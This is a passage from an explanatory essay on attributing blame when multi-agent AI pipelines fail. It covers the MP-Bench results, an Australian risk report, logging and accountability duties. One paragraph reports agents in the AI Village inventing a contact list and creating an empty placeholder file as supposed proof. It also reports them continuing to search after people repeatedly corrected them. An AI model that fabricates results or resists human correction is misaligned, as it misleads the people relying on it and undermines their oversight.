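Tang and colleagues applied the method to simulated economies, markets and social networks to explain events such as market crashes. Four agents acting five times each produce 20 actions, which can combine in more than a million ways. The researchers estimated the scores from 1,000 samples, which still required evaluating roughly 20,000 altered runs. Experts must also supply a safe alternative for each action. When some actions are replaced, the others stay fixed, even if the agents would have responded differently to the change. The method is practical in a fast simulation but rarely in a working pipeline.

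### When experts blame different steps

Even with a complete trace and no time pressure, people may disagree about which step was the mistake. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failed run can have several valid attributions, because people have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks it acceptable to begin by writing code, so they blame different steps.

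The MP-Bench benchmark has 289 traces from the same two kinds of system as Who&When. Three experts, who had passed an interview and a trial, independently judged every step, explaining each fault they marked and what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked language models to attribute each failure several times, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. The researchers conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks largely because those benchmarks accepted only one answer.

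The evidence supports part of this conclusion. Disagreement doesn't prove that both experts are right, since one may have overlooked something. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked and didn't have to choose the earliest decisive one, which gave them more room to differ. A model that answers several times also has more chances to match one of the experts. The written explanations are more persuasive than the 60 per cent figure, because a reader can see from them whether two experts applied different standards or one made a mistake.

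MP-Bench ranks steps by how many of its three experts blamed them. A developer can start with the steps that all three blamed and treat the others as questions about how the system ought to work.

### Incomplete records, unclear steps and diffuse causation

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes three ways attribution fails. The simplest is an incomplete record. If the Ardley pipeline kept only the final report, nobody could tell whether the searcher or the analyst had introduced a wrong figure.

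Attribution can also fail when the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. The Australian report treats both this and incomplete records as problems that better record-keeping can solve. That seems too optimistic, because the experts in both benchmarks had full traces and were still unsure or disagreed. More detail about what each agent understood might help, but it can't settle what the agents should have done.

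The hardest case is diffuse causation, in which a failure has no decisive error because it arose from many individually reasonable actions. If the five service agents each paid their customer $20, stopping any one payment would still leave $80, and meeting the $40 cap would require stopping three. The third Ardley run has no decisive error either, unless an investigator counts the analyst's vague label as a mistake.

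The Australian report says that responsibility for a diffuse failure can only be assigned to the participating agents as a group. This is a fair description of the cause, but it doesn't tell a developer what to change.

Developers can sometimes repair such a run without blaming any agent. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel plan with a budget of $3,000. The agents found family accommodation for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each choice was valid, but together they were $600 over budget. The paper's system checks which requirements the plan has not met and which results it can keep. Here, it can keep the route and the transport, then look for accommodation within the remaining $2,280.

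This raised accuracy from 58.0 to 84.8 per cent on 9,000 tasks and used about 18 per cent more tokens. The system uses language models to extract the requirements from the user's request, so it may miss requirements the user never stated. A client who didn't say which twelve months "2025" meant could still get the wrong comparison.

### Who did it, who authorised it and who designed it

Finding the agent that caused a failure doesn't settle who should answer for it. In an example from the Australian report, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The company then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating with a seller's agent. The buying agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

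The buying agent made the purchase, so it is the immediate cause. The company had authorised it to buy servers, but that authority no longer covered the price it paid. The people who built the system let the agent check its authority once instead of before every commitment, and the Australian report traces the purchase to this flaw. Correcting the design would prevent similar purchases in future, whereas correcting the agent's final step would have prevented only this one. The seller may have done nothing wrong, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

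It can also be hard to assign blame when one agent hands a task to another. In another example, a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. An investigator could blame the chatbot for the omission or the booking agent for the guess. But a form with fields for the airport and class would have shown the booking agent what was missing, so whoever designed the handoff could have prevented both.

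Even when investigators know which agent acted, they may not know on whose behalf. The Australian report calls this a failure of principal attribution, where a principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. It can happen because several people share one account, because an agent serves many users without recording who asked for what, or because nothing links the agent's identity to a responsible person. Unlike diffuse causation, these problems have known solutions, since companies already manage staff accounts and permissions.

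### Records and duties

The Australian report recommends logging each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate results, along with the context needed to understand them. It also suggests recording how the receiving agent interpreted each message. In the third Ardley run, such a record would have shown the writer treating the column headed "2025" as a calendar year. Each running copy of an agent should have its own lasting identity, because copies of the same agent are otherwise impossible to tell apart in a log.

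Shared files need similar records of who created them and from what source. In 2025, agents in the AI Village spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that OpenAI's o3 had invented. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty, suitably named file, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. They kept looking even after people repeatedly told them it didn't. A record of the file's origin would have exposed the problem. Inventing the list was probably the decisive error, but the empty file and the agents' resistance to correction made its effects much worse. The platform's operator eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information.

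Keeping more records doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them. The Australian report suggests testing this by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished runs, then measuring how accurate they are and how long they take. An agent's written reasoning needs particular caution because it doesn't always match what the model acted on.

The most useful proposal is to assign accountability before anything goes wrong. Each agent should have a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The owner of the whole system, the people who approve its actions and those who run particular checks can also have duties. Someone then has to answer for a failure even if investigators never find a decisive error. If a company were accountable only when somebody could identify the faulty step, it would benefit from keeping poor records.

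Several organisations can each hold a complete log and still be unable to explain a failure, because no log follows events from one organisation to another. For agents that work across companies, the Australian report recommends shared identities and a common log that nobody can alter without being noticed. Each company would sign the records of its own agents. A signature shows that the company stands by its record but doesn't prove that the record is true. The companies also need to agree in advance on how to divide liability and settle disputes.

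Automated attribution is too unreliable to decide who is liable for a failure. A method that finds the right step in 29 per cent of long traces would usually point to the wrong one, and Wang and colleagues warn against using their method for judgement or accountability without human oversight. Automated attribution is more useful for finding patterns over many runs. All three early GPT-4o methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. Developers can use this result to decide which agent to improve first.

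### When no agent was at fault

A pipeline's developers have the strongest responsibility for failures caused by how its parts fit together. In the third Ardley run, the developer could read both the analyst's and the writer's instructions, while neither agent needed to see the other's. The developer could have removed the ambiguity by requiring a start and end date for every figure, and therefore can't defend the pipeline by showing that each agent passed its own tests. But no developer can foresee every combination, and it is reasonable to expect more care with a contract or a medical decision than with a holiday itinerary.

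The organisation that deploys a pipeline decides what to use it for and which results go out without human review. It also knows more about the stakes. The firm that sends out the Ardley report can see that a client may invest based on it, and can have someone check the main figures against the filings. The Australian report leaves the deploying organisation to weigh the risk and choose the controls, so the organisation can't pass all the responsibility to the software's developer.

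A failure can also result from the developer's and the deploying firm's instructions combined. Suppose the developer told the analyst agent to use financial years, and the firm later told the writer agent to use calendar years. Each instruction is sensible, but depending on how the two parties work together, neither may have seen both. Their contract should specify who tests the pipeline after such a change. If it doesn't, the firm is the more natural one to answer for the failure because it made the change, provided the developer had told it which convention the analyst used.

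Model makers are less responsible when the instructions clash, because they normally know nothing about the pipeline. They are more responsible for habits that their models bring to many pipelines. The Australian report points out that companies train most models to deal with a single user and to be agreeable, which makes them poor at keeping different people's information apart and too ready to accept a group's view. A developer can work around these habits, but only the model maker can change the training, and it can also test groups of agents for them before release. If the model maker also runs the agent for its customer, the report treats both as joint deployers, so they should share a deployer's duties. The report makes no policy recommendations, however, and courts may divide the liability differently.
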